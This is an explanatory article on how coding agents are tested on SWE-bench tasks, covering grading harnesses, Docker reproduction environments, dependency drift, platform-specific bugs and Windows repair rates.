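# How coding agents are evaluated on real-world bug reports: reproduction environments, mock test scripts and why results are hard to reproduce

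## How a coding agent is tested on a GitHub bug report

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) joined to software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. Testers usually give the agent a bug report from a real software project, let it attempt a repair, and then run tests on the changed code. The agent's repair rate, also called the "resolved rate" or "resolution rate" in papers, is the share of bugs for which the changed code passes the tests. Since 2024, AI companies have routinely published this rate when they release a model.

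Coding agents are tested on material from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users of a project file issues, which are bug reports or requests for new features. To fix a bug, a developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The changes are written as a patch, a text that lists which lines to remove and which to add. GitHub keeps a project's history as a chain of saved states, or commits, so anyone can go back to the base commit, the state of the code just before the fix. Most established projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run some piece of the code and check the result. A careful developer includes a test for the bug in the pull request.

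A fixed bug therefore comes with nearly everything needed to test an agent, and Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned 2,294 of them into the benchmark *SWE-bench*. The agent is given the issue and starts from the base commit. The fix that the developers merged is the reference solution, called the gold patch. Tests from the same pull request check the agent's fix.

Those tests fall into two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the base commit and passes once the gold patch is applied. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an edit that passes the fail-to-pass tests has solved the issue, and one that passes the pass-to-pass tests has not broken unrelated parts of the code.

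Old code rarely runs on a new computer without setup, because it needs specific versions of Python and third-party libraries. Benchmark makers therefore use an image, a stored file system with all the required software installed. They then start a container, which is a running copy of the image isolated from the rest of the machine. Most use a program called Docker for both. SWE-bench has one Docker image per task, with the project installed at the base commit.

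The evaluation harness is the part of the benchmark that applies the agent's patch, runs the tests and records whether the patch passed. It is easy to confuse with the scaffold, which is the software around the agent's language model. A language model by itself only produces text. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) describes a typical scaffold as providing functions that the model can call to move through the code, find relevant passages, edit files and run tests, over many rounds in which the output of one step feeds into the next.

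### One bug from report to verdict

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and part of it checks whether a username is acceptable. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, told its developers that the check had a hole. The bug became the SWE-bench task django-11099. (The number is that of the pull request. Django keeps its bug reports on its own tracker, where this one is ticket 30257.)

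The check tested usernames against a regular expression, or text pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them means "one or more", and the `$` marks the end. But in Python `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username ending in an invisible line break passed the check. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, and called the change trivial.

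The gold patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, makes the same one-line change in two places, once for the validator that accepts only ASCII letters and once for the one that accepts letters from any script:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The patch differs slightly from Grosse's proposal. During review, someone noticed that the new tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The patch's author found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in these validators and went back to `^`.

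An agent attempting the task gets the text of the report, a little over a hundred words, and the Django code at the base commit. It does not see the discussion described above, the gold patch or the new tests. Jimenez and colleagues count about 6,400 files and 407,000 lines of code in the average Django task, so finding the right place is often a large part of the work. Here it takes little work because Grosse named the module and wrote out a working pattern. This makes django-11099 useful for illustrating the procedure but not for judging how hard the benchmark is.

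In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) print the report as agents receive it and use a language model to summarise how two agents handled it. One agent first looked in a directory that did not exist, then found the file and changed both patterns. Its first two scripts for reproducing the bug failed because Django's settings were missing. A third script tested the patterns on their own and showed that the new ones reject a trailing newline, but the agent never showed that the old ones accept it. It submitted its work without running Django's test suite. The other agent was more careful. It compared the old and new patterns on names with and without a newline, made the edit, and ran Django's authentication tests, all 494 of which passed.

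Those 494 passes are little evidence that the bug is fixed, however, because they come from tests that Django already had while the bug was in the code. The tests used to judge the fix are added only after the agent has finished.

According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the harness takes one line of structured text per task, with the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The harness receives no record of how the agent produced the patch, so grading can't take into account how carefully the agent worked.

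Jimenez and colleagues describe a fixed grading sequence. The harness resets the code to the base commit, installs it, adds the pull request's tests, and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the harness trims it, recalculates its line numbers and tries again. A patch that still does not apply scores zero. The harness then runs only the test files that the pull request changed and converts the printed output into a pass or fail for each test.

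The relevant file for this bug contains Django's validator tests. Debian's copy, *test_validators.py*, comes from a later Django release, 4.2.27, and has one test for each of the two username validators. Each test checks a list of valid names, such as "joe" and "jean-marc", and then a list of invalid ones, ending with "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The validator must raise an error for every invalid name. The test fails if the pattern uses `$`, which accepts that last name, and passes if it uses `\Z`. Other tests in the file check password rules, such as minimum length, that the gold patch doesn't change. These can serve as pass-to-pass tests, which catch repairs that break something else.

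Both agents started the pattern with `\A`, where the developers had kept `^`. This should not matter, because the tests check which names the validators accept, and both versions accept the same names. Johnson and Helm do not report whether either run passed, but I see nothing in the edits that would make either fail.

A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as failed. There is no partial credit, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as an agent that submits nothing. In the original SWE-bench, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically only one test checks whether the reported bug is gone.

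The repair rate is then the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks. The harness separates tasks where the tests ran and did not pass from tasks that produced no result because a patch did not apply, a container did not start or a run exceeded its time limit. It also flags failures that probably came from the infrastructure, and others that either the environment or the patch could have caused, but it leaves them in the totals. A container that never started therefore counts against the agent when the rate is calculated over all tasks. Using only the graded tasks gives a higher rate for the same run.

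### The SWE-bench family

Most of the evidence on this procedure comes from three related benchmarks. The original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, of which the best model at the time resolved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench released SWE-bench Verified, for which software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and OpenAI kept 500 that they had found sound. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be harder. Its gold patches average 107 lines across four files, against 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original, and 731 of its 1,865 tasks are public. The best result on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it because of faulty tests and memorised fixes, and recommended Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that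 the best models then went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of Pro in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in the same article, after an audit found many broken tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

### Validity, reproducibility and comparability

People who argue about a repair rate are often arguing about different questions, such as whether it measures bug fixing, whether a second run would reproduce it, and whether it can be compared with someone else's rate. Each question needs different evidence, so answering one does not settle the others.

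A score is valid if it measures bug fixing. The tests in django-11099 check behaviour, so they should accept any pattern that rejects the right names. If a test had compared the pattern's text with `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, both agents would have failed despite fixing the bug correctly. If the developers had tested only one of the two validators, an agent could have passed by repairing that one and leaving the other broken. An agent can also pass by producing a fix from memory. OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to recite the django-11099 fix from little more than the task's identifier.

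A result is reproducible if a second run gives the same score. A coding agent may write a different patch on each run because language models choose their words partly at random. Johnson and Helm therefore define an agent's true score as the average, over all tasks, of its probability of solving each one. A single run only estimates this average. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving 100 of the 500 Verified tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400. If the 100 outcomes are independent, its score has a standard deviation of one percentage point from run to run, which is enough to reorder neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

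The verdict on an unchanged patch can also change between runs. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the causes of spurious test failures in the original SWE-bench. The harness stores results under a run name that the user chooses, and the SWE-bench guide warns that submitting new patches under an old name returns the old verdicts. The score then looks reproducible only because the harness has reused earlier results.

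Two published scores may not be comparable because they may cover different tasks. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Epoch also reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. An agent that resolves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80.0%, but it would score 82.6% on Epoch's 484 tasks if the 16 omitted tasks were among those it failed.

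The scaffold can matter far more than that. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3% with CodeR, a later one. These scores measure the model and scaffold together, but many headlines name only the model. SWE-bench therefore publishes a separate comparison of models that all use the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on Verified.

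## How a Docker image rebuilds the software as it was when the bug was reported

An agent that attempts the username bug needs Django as it stood in 2019, together with a Python version and libraries that this old code can run on. Benchmark makers write the instructions for assembling such a system in a Dockerfile, a text file that Docker carries out line by line to produce an image. Epoch AI has published the files behind another Django task, django-13371. These five lines, shortened and taken from different places in the files, do most of the work:

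```
FROM ubuntu:22.04
conda create -n testbed python=3.6
asgiref >= 3.3.2
git reset --hard 3a9f192b...
python -m pip install -e .
```

The build starts from Ubuntu 22.04, a version of the Linux operating system, and adds some system programs. Conda, a program that installs software into separate folders called environments, then sets up Python 3.6. Next, Python's standard installer, pip, installs the libraries on Django's list of requirements, downloading them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public website where developers publish Python packages. One entry on the list allows version 3.3.2 or any later version of a library named asgiref. The script then copies Django from GitHub and resets it to the base commit, identified by the long hexadecimal number. The last line installs Django in a mode that uses the copied files directly, so an agent's edits take effect without reinstalling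 it.

The benchmark makers then check that the environment shows the bug. They add the pull request's tests to the base commit and run them, apply the gold patch, and run them again. They compare the two logs to list the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues dropped a candidate task if the installation failed or if no test went from failing to passing. The lists therefore depend on the environment in which the tests were run. If a test failed on both runs because a library was missing, it is on neither list and the harness ignores it. Tests that passed on both runs have to pass in every later environment too.

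SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes a build in three stages: a base image with common tools, about 60 environment images that each hold a Python version and a set of libraries, and an instance image for each task. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each of which records the file changes made by one instruction, and keeps only one copy of any layer that several images share. Two Django tasks a week apart need almost the same libraries, so all 850 Django tasks use just 12 environment images. This saves a lot of disk space and build time, but one bad library in a Django environment image could break about 70 tasks at once.

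### Conda environments and the change to Docker

The first SWE-bench harness used conda without Docker and created the environments directly on the tester's computer. A conda environment has its own Python and libraries, but programs inside it still depend on the computer's operating system, compilers and user settings. Many of the early installation lists also did not specify exact library versions.

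Users soon had problems. Ecosyste.ms' *swe-bench/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*, which lists what people filed on the benchmark's GitHub page, includes reports that the harness could not create its environments (#55), that conda failed to install old versions of Python (#71) and that a user could not replicate basic results (#74). The most worrying is #68, whose title describes pass-to-pass tests that failed on the original program. If a test fails before anyone changes the code, an agent will normally fail the task however good its repair is.

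SWE-bench first tried to fix this by specifying versions more tightly. In its changelog, SWE-bench warns against using several releases from early 2024 because some of their configurations had to be validated again. Version 1.1.0, dated 15 April 2024, gave explicit versions for the PyPI packages. Safety CLI, a service that tracks Python packages, also lists a corrected version of astroid, the code-parsing library used by pylint, which is one of the 12 projects.

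This did not solve the problem. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), published on 27 June, explains that results still varied with the platform and the user's configuration, and calls the conda approach "underspecified" in hindsight. Version 2.0.0 of the harness, released the same day, gave each task its own Docker image. A container brings its own system libraries and compilers along with Python, so two testers who run the same image run nearly the same software. (They still share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with their own machines, and the type of processor can matter too.)

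With the new harness, the gold patch consistently passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks and on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench gives no matching figure for the conda harness, so it is hard to say how much Docker helped. But in the images the makers tested, broken environments could lower an agent's score by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

Other testers did not necessarily have those images, because the 2024 harness built images on each tester's machine and by default discarded the instance images after a run. Two testers who ran the benchmark six months apart could follow the same instructions and end up with different software.

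### Why one Dockerfile gives different images

A Dockerfile specifies what goes into an image, and Docker downloads most of it when somebody builds the image. In the Django example, the base commit's number identifies one exact state of the code, but the other components can vary between builds. `ubuntu:22.04` is a label that its publisher moves to a new image after each round of updates. `python=3.6` lets conda choose among the 3.6 releases. `asgiref >= 3.3.2` allows every later version, including those released after the bug was reported. Pinning a dependency means naming one exact version, and Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's Dockerfiles generally don't pin their dependencies.

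Sphinx, a documentation generator and one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, shows what can go wrong. It fills in its page templates with the Jinja2 library. Suppose that a task uses a Sphinx version from 2020 and that its recipe sets no upper limit on the Jinja2 version. An image built in December 2021 gets Jinja2 3.0.3, the newest release at that time. Sphinx works, and a test that generates a small page passes both before and after the gold patch, so it goes on the pass-to-pass list.

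Someone else builds the image in December 2022 and gets a 3.1 release. Jinja2 3.1.0 had removed the function `escape` from `jinja2.utils`, where older programs used it. The resulting error, `module 'jinja2.utils' has no attribute 'escape'`, appears in *ban jinja2@3.1.0 as it's buggy*, a code change by developers who ran into the error and blocked that release. The page test now stops with an error before the agent has done anything, and it will stop with the same error after the agent's patch or the gold patch is applied. Since the test is on the pass-to-pass list, all agents fail the task unless they also adapt Sphinx to the new Jinja2, which the issue never mentions.

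This incompatibility broke the build of Python's own documentation, which used Sphinx 3.2.1. Van Kemenade and Olko (2022) had to pin Jinja in March 2022 to get the documentation to build again, in *Fix documentation build by pinning Jinja version to 3.0.3*. More than two years later, a user reported that SWE-bench did not pin Jinja2 for Sphinx (#241) and then proposed holding it below version 3.1 (#243), as listed in Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*.

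The same list has several similar cases from the months after the move to Docker. An updated version of pandas, a data library, caused trouble for the xarray tasks (#187), version 1.25.2 of the numerical library numpy caused an error in an astropy task (#225), and Flask's dependencies needed repair (#204). The sqlfluff tasks failed because of a "yanked" package (#199), meaning a release that its developer had withdrawn from PyPI as faulty. Pip skips a yanked release unless someone asks for that exact version, so the proposed fix was to pin it (#200).

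The title of a later entry on Ecosyste.ms reports that five tasks in SWE-bench Verified fail with the gold patch (#267). The same user then proposed new dependencies for some astropy tasks (#268), so changed libraries probably caused at least some of these failures. Five tasks are worth one percentage point on Verified, and averaging over more runs would not remove the error, because the same tasks fail every time.

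A tester can find most of these failures by running the gold patch before any agent, and the harness has an option for this. If the gold patch fails, the environment or the tests are at fault. The tester also has to run the tests on the unrepaired base commit, because running the gold patch can't reveal a fail-to-pass test that already passes there. This could happen if the reported bug came from the way a project used some library, and a newer release of that library made the bug disappear. An agent could then resolve the task with any harmless edit.

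In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured how common such drift is. They took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. The researchers could compare the old and new packages for 1,096 images. Of these, only 70 had the same version of every package as before, and half had changes in at least 22.6% of their packages.

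Most of these changes were small. When Malka and colleagues ignored differences in the last part of the version number, which usually marks minor corrections, half of the images differed in fewer than 3% of their packages. The typical rebuilt image therefore probably still works, though the study did not run any project's tests to check. But these recipes were under two years old, and some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015, which leaves far more time for an incompatible release to appear.

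### Pinning, stored images and dated package indexes

Pinning is the easiest remedy. In the Sphinx example, changing one line would keep Jinja2 at 3.0.3. Pinning thoroughly takes more work, because each library brings in others that also need pins, and someone has to find old versions that work together. Pins can cause problems later. Sphinx's *MarkupSafe and Jinja pins are preventing building documentation* records that limits on two libraries prevented people from building the documentation for newer versions of Flask. Pins also block security updates, although this matters less in an isolated test container than on a public website.

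Malka and colleagues found only a weak link between following the usual advice on Dockerfiles, which includes pinning, and getting the same image again. Together, the recommendations they tested explained about 5% of the variation in whether a build succeeded and 12% of the variation in exact package versions. They suspect that other factors, such as changes in the base image, mattered more. Pinning may still help, but a few pinned lines leave much of the system free to change. And a pin doesn't help if the file it names is no longer online. *From Bugs to Benchmarks*, a 2025 survey of bug collections, names inaccessible dependencies as the main reason old bugs stop being reproducible, and recommends keeping copies of those dependencies.

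A stored image goes further, because it keeps the result of the build. The tester downloads the image and installs nothing. This only works if the image is complete. *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair* (2019) objected that BugSwarm, an earlier collection of bugs in Docker images, left out the applications' dependencies, so these could still change or go missing. (BugSwarm's makers disputed the review.)

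A Docker image usually has a tag such as `latest`, which its owner can move to a different image at any time. It also has a digest, a long number computed from its contents, which changes if any file changes. A tester who reports the digest therefore lets others fetch exactly the same image, as long as somebody keeps it online. Of 3,620 images that Malka and colleagues traced to a public address, 2,079 were no longer accessible.

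Once the stored copy is gone, the digest is of little use for checking a replacement. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles and managed to build an image for 1,123 of them. When Solarin built each of these twice with the same tools, only 30 pairs (2.7%) were bit-for-bit identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 78.7% still differed. A benchmark doesn't need images to match this exactly. Many of the differences were in log files, caches and the order of files, which would affect few tests. A rebuilt image with a new digest may well produce the same test results, but the tester has to run the tests to know.

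A third remedy is to rebuild from a package index frozen at a date. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update old code to work with newer libraries, puts a filter in front of the index that hides every release after a chosen day. Pip otherwise works as usual. With a cutoff in December 2021, the Sphinx example would get Jinja2 3.0.3 whenever it was built, and nobody would have to work out by hand which versions to pin. *TimeMachine-bench* used this method to collect 1,145 projects that worked in an old environment and failed in a newer one. Because the projects were selected for failing, this number is not an estimate of how often updates break code.

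The filter can't bring back a deleted package, and it currently covers only Python, so Ubuntu's packages would need a dated archive too. The cutoff date can also be unlucky. For example, a date just after the release of Jinja2 3.1.0 would rebuild the broken version of Python's documentation.

I expect stored images to be the best default for running a benchmark, with pinned recipes as a backup in case the images become unavailable. SWE-bench's harness now downloads ready-made images from Docker Hub, a public image store, unless the user asks for a local build (*swebench 5.0.2*, 2026).

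### Epoch AI's image registry

The main obstacle to storing images used to be their size. SWE-bench put the disk space for a full set at about 2,000 GB. Epoch AI found this figure too high when it prepared a public registry, a server from which anyone can download the images. The original images took up 684 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB) when each shared layer was counted once. Epoch then reduced this about tenfold by moving files into layers that more tasks could share.

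| Set of tasks | Original images | Epoch AI's images |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2,290 images) | 684 GiB | 67 GiB |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 images) | 189 GiB | 30 GiB |

In django-13371, for example, the task's own layer was 330 MB, of which 291 MB was Django's development history. Each Django task had its own copy of that history. Epoch moved the download of Django into the environment image, and the task's own layer shrank to 40 MB. Epoch did the same with a large set of typesetting and video software for some tasks from matplotlib, a plotting library, and each task's own layer fell from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

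The age of the software caused problems even when Epoch's engineer tried to stop pip from keeping copies of its downloads. The engineer set `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1`, as current documentation advises, and some images then failed to build. The oldest tasks use Python 3.5, for which conda installs pip 10, and pip versions before 19 crash on that setting. Setting it to 0 disables the cache in all versions, although 0 looks as if it would enable it.

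Epoch ran all 500 Verified tasks on one rented machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. This took 62 minutes with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 63 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or about eight seconds per task. The developers of OpenHands, a widely used scaffold, had reported more than ten minutes per task on a single machine. The images account for only part of the difference, because Epoch also had generous limits on how fast it could send requests to the models and probably used a more powerful machine.

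Epoch could not build four of the 2,294 images, though none of the four is in Verified. Its images carried only the tag `latest` when it announced them, so testers can record the digest to be sure of the version. Epoch's own evaluations still install dependencies as specified in SWE-bench 2.1.0, according to its benchmark page. That version dates from October 2024, so a laboratory with newer images may be running some tasks with different libraries.

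### Repairing Dockerfiles that no longer build

Many projects have their own Dockerfile, but a benchmark maker who checks out the base commit can't always use it, because the Dockerfile may not match the code in that same commit. *Taming the Drift* (2026) calls this "Dockerfile drift", a narrower sense of drift than the changes in outside libraries described above. In one example, the developers of a tool called httpx raised the minimum version of the Go programming language to 1.23.0 but left the Dockerfile at 1.21.4. The build stopped at the line that downloads Go libraries, although the line to correct was the one that chooses the Go version.

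The researchers searched 13,360 GitHub projects, 1,775 of which had Dockerfiles, and collected failed builds over three months ending in September 2025. They kept 1,040 builds whose code and Dockerfile they could still retrieve. About 65% of the failures occurred while a tool such as pip was installing libraries or building the application, and only 3% came from faulty instructions in the Dockerfile. Despite its name, the collection also includes 112 failures of the build service, such as full disks and failed uploads, which have nothing to do with drift.

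The researchers' repair tool, Cadre, maps which files each line of the Dockerfile depends on, and a language model uses the map to choose what to read before it writes a fix. They tested it on 653 of the failures, after removing 387 that timed out with every tool. Cadre repaired 230, or 35.2%. The same model without the map repaired 28.5%, and a tool with fixed rules repaired 9.3%. The model was DeepSeek-V3, which is now old, so a current one would probably do better.

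For a benchmark, though, the more serious limitation is that a repair counted as successful if the new Dockerfile built without an error. Nobody ran the project's tests in the resulting image. In the Sphinx example, the image with the wrong Jinja2 could also build without an error. A benchmark maker who uses such a tool, or an agent, to repair an environment still has to run the tests before and after applying the gold patch.

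### Failures that come with time in a stored image

Even in a complete image with a fixed digest, tests can start to fail because some depend on things outside the image, such as the date. A container takes the time from the machine it runs on, so an image from 2024 started in 2027 runs with a 2027 clock. A project that tests encrypted connections may keep a certificate among its test files, and once the certificate expires, the connection fails and so does the test. Other tests assume that a fixed date lies in the future, and they can fail once that date arrives. None of the SWE-bench issue titles that Ecosyste.ms lists mentions an expired certificate or a clock, so it is unclear how often this has affected the benchmark.

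Pins and digests don't help here, since nothing in the image has changed. A tester can instead run the tests with a tool such as libfaketime, which gives programs a chosen date in place of the real one. One side effect is that, with the clock set back to 2019, a program may reject a real website's certificate as not yet valid.

Downloads during the test run can also change the software being tested. SWE-bench's Sphinx tasks run their tests through tox, a tool that can first create a new Python environment and install packages into it. One user reported that tox was doing this during evaluation even though the image already had an environment (#170), and proposed a change to stop it (#171). As long as tox does this, a tester with a perfectly preserved image can still get whatever packages PyPI offers that day, or an error if a package is no longer available.

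*Active SWE*, a more recent collection of tasks, guards against this by putting the dependencies into the image and setting `PIP_NO_INDEX=1`, which stops pip from using the package index. A missing library then causes an error on the first run, while the makers are still checking the task.

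## Bugs that depend on the operating system or the processor

A stored image can preserve a project's libraries for years, but it does not contain a whole operating system. A container shares its host's kernel, and the Linux, Windows and macOS kernels differ in how they open files, start programs and control hardware. Docker (2020) explains that developers must therefore build each container for a particular operating system, and that a container of Linux programs can't run directly on Windows, or vice versa.

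Docker is available for Windows and Mac computers, but according to Microsoft's *What is Docker?*, Linux containers on these computers run inside a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. SWE-bench therefore tells Windows users to install WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. Testers with a Linux server, a Windows laptop and a Mac all run the benchmark on Linux. This makes their results easier to reproduce, but none of them will see a bug that occurs only on Windows or macOS. Windows containers exist but need a Windows host, and there is no equivalent for macOS.

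### Images for another processor

An image is also tied to a family of processors. SWE-bench's base image is for x86_64, the family of Intel and AMD processors found in most servers. Recent Macs and some cloud servers have ARM processors, which use different machine instructions. These machines can run the image only through an emulator such as QEMU, which translates the instructions as the program runs. Docker warns that building images this way can be much slower, especially when the build involves compiling code.

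Tests also run more slowly under emulation. *How do I run SWE-bench on Apple Silicon or AWS Graviton* reports a 6.3-fold speedup from replacing emulation with native ARM images. Emulation should not normally change what a program computes, but a slow test run can exceed the harness's time limit.

Not every task has a native image. The same engineer got 1,798 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks to run natively. The other 496, from scikit-learn, matplotlib and xarray, need compiled conda packages that nobody has published for ARM. Epoch AI offers 1,819 ARM images but has not tested them, and SWE-bench calls its own ARM support experimental. A native image can also change a test result. NumPy's `longdouble` type has 80 bits on x86 Linux and 128 on ARM Linux, so a test that checks the last digits of a calculation may pass on one and fail on the other.

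### How the system affects bugs and tests

File paths are the most familiar difference between operating systems. Linux separates folders with `/` and Windows with `\`. The Python expression `path.split("/")[-1]` extracts `run.txt` from `/logs/run.txt`, but returns `C:\logs\run.txt` unchanged. A test that creates a file and extracts its name this way will pass on Linux and fail on Windows.

File locking causes bugs that are harder to spot in the code. Windows normally prevents a file from being deleted while a program has it open, while Linux removes the file from its folder and lets the program keep using it. A program that deletes a temporary file before closing it can therefore crash on Windows but work on Linux.

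The default text encoding in many Python versions depends on the locale, the system's language and region settings. On a Western European Windows machine, the default is often Windows-1252, so Python reads an "é" saved in the more common UTF-8 encoding as "Ã©". The testing software can have the same problem. Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, a benchmark that keeps adding recent tasks, tells Windows users to switch Python to UTF-8 if the evaluation script has trouble decoding text. In a Linux container with no locale set, Python 3.6 falls back to ASCII and stops with an error at the "é".

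Windows programs also traditionally end each line of text with a carriage return and a newline, while Linux programs use only the newline. Python adds the carriage return by default when it writes text on Windows. A test will therefore fail if it compares the new file byte by byte with a copy saved on Linux, even though the visible text is the same.

Two Linux images can differ in their system libraries and fonts. Matplotlib's tests compare newly drawn plots with stored pictures. A different version of FreeType, a library that draws letters, can change enough pixels to make a test fail. *Fork of SWE-bench*, a modified copy of the early harness, lists FreeType, the Comic Neue font and Microsoft's core fonts among the packages to install before running the benchmark. It also notes that on some Linux distributions `sh` runs dash, a shell that doesn't support the `source` command used in the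 benchmark's scripts.

Containers usually have no display, so on Linux a test that opens a window with Tk, Python's standard graphical interface toolkit, stops with an error unless the tester provides a virtual screen. A virtual screen and any missing fonts are easy to add to the container image.

A graphics card is harder to supply. Code written for an NVIDIA card needs the card and a matching driver on the host, and projects often skip tests of that code when no card is present. A test skipped both before and after the gold patch can't become a fail-to-pass test. CoreWeave's *Run the SWE-bench LLM benchmark on SUNK using Docker-in-Docker with GPU resources* describes a different problem: a SWE-bench image that failed to build on a machine with NVIDIA H200 cards. But the failing command only installs general tools such as git and Python, so the graphics cards may not have been the cause.

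### A Windows report tested on Linux

Benchmark makers can change the platform of a bug report without anyone noticing. The SWE-bench task pylint-4551 comes from a user of pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes and is part of pylint. The user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give the expected type of a value. The report ends with a version string:

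```
Python 3.6.0 |Anaconda custom (64-bit)| ... [MSC v.1900 64 bit (AMD64)]
```

"MSC" is Microsoft's C compiler, so the user was running Python 3.6 on Windows. OpenAI has published part of a test log for the same task, which contains this path:

```
/opt/miniconda3/envs/testbed/lib/python3.9/importlib/__init__.py
```

This path is from a Python 3.9 installation on Linux. The later Python version is not necessarily a mistake, because the environment has to work with the code as it was just before the fix, and that code can be years newer than the report.

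The change does no harm here, because Pyreverse ignored type hints on Linux as well as on Windows. It also didn't cause the error in OpenAI's log, which occurred because the tests require a function name that isn't in the report. But if the user had reported a crash when deleting a file, the same change could have prevented an agent from reproducing the bug.

Tests, as well as bugs, can depend on the operating system. OpenAI says that some original SWE-bench tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or the Python version, and that this could make models look less capable than they are. It does not name the affected tests or say how many there were. The problem would have been worse before SWE-bench moved to Docker, when tests ran on the tester's own operating system.

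### Dropping, imitating or running the other system

When a bug needs another system, benchmark makers can drop the task, imitate that system inside Linux, or run the real one.

Such tasks are often dropped automatically. If a bug occurs only on Windows, its test will usually pass on Linux even before the fix, so the task has no fail-to-pass test and SWE-bench's selection procedure removes it. A pull request that fixes several things can still be selected if another of its tests fails before the fix and passes after it, but the harness then never checks the Windows part of the repair.

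Some benchmark makers deliberately drop tests. Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) collected 407 tasks from 19 mobile apps for *MobileDev-Bench* and ran them in Linux containers. They left out Android tests that need an emulator (a simulated phone) because they doubted that the results would be reproducible. The remaining tests can check an app's calculations and data handling, but the score leaves out much of what goes wrong on an actual phone.

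Imitating Windows on Linux lets a benchmark keep more tasks. Python programs often check `sys.platform`, which is `"win32"` on Windows, and a test on Linux can temporarily replace the value so that the program takes its Windows branch. This works well for paths, because a path is only text and Python includes the Windows path rules on every system, in the `ntpath` module. It works badly for file locking, because Linux will delete an open file whatever `sys.platform` contains. The test can check that the program closes the file first, but not that Windows would then allow the deletion, so an agent's score on such tests depends on how well the test writers understood Windows.

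Patching the check also doesn't install missing software. Django's requirements include `colorama; sys.platform == 'win32'`, which makes pip install a library for coloured terminal text only on Windows. Pip skips this entry in a Linux image, so code that needs the library may fail in a test that simulates Windows.

Running the real system avoids these doubts. It is also more work, and so far it has produced small benchmarks.

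### Repair rates on Windows

SWE-bench-Live added a set of Windows tasks in March 2026. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes an expanded version based on a sample of 600 Windows-specific issues from January 2025 to May 2026. A language model identified the issues specific to Windows and filtered out those with unreliable descriptions, which left 322. An agent then built 227 of the projects in Windows containers and found a working way to rebuild the code and read the test results for 182. Only 65 of these had a test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

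The tasks cover seven programming languages, and agents work on them with PowerShell, a Windows command language. Three common scaffolds, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, do not support Windows containers, so the researchers wrote a simple scaffold, Win-agent, with tools similar to SWE-agent's. The table compares Win-agent's results with SWE-agent's on the project's Linux tasks.

| Model | Linux tasks, SWE-agent | Windows tasks, Win-agent |
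|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues write that success rates drop on Windows for all models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better there. The Windows percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 60, not 65, so they probably come from an earlier version of the set. With 60 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped by more than twice that, about 13 points each.

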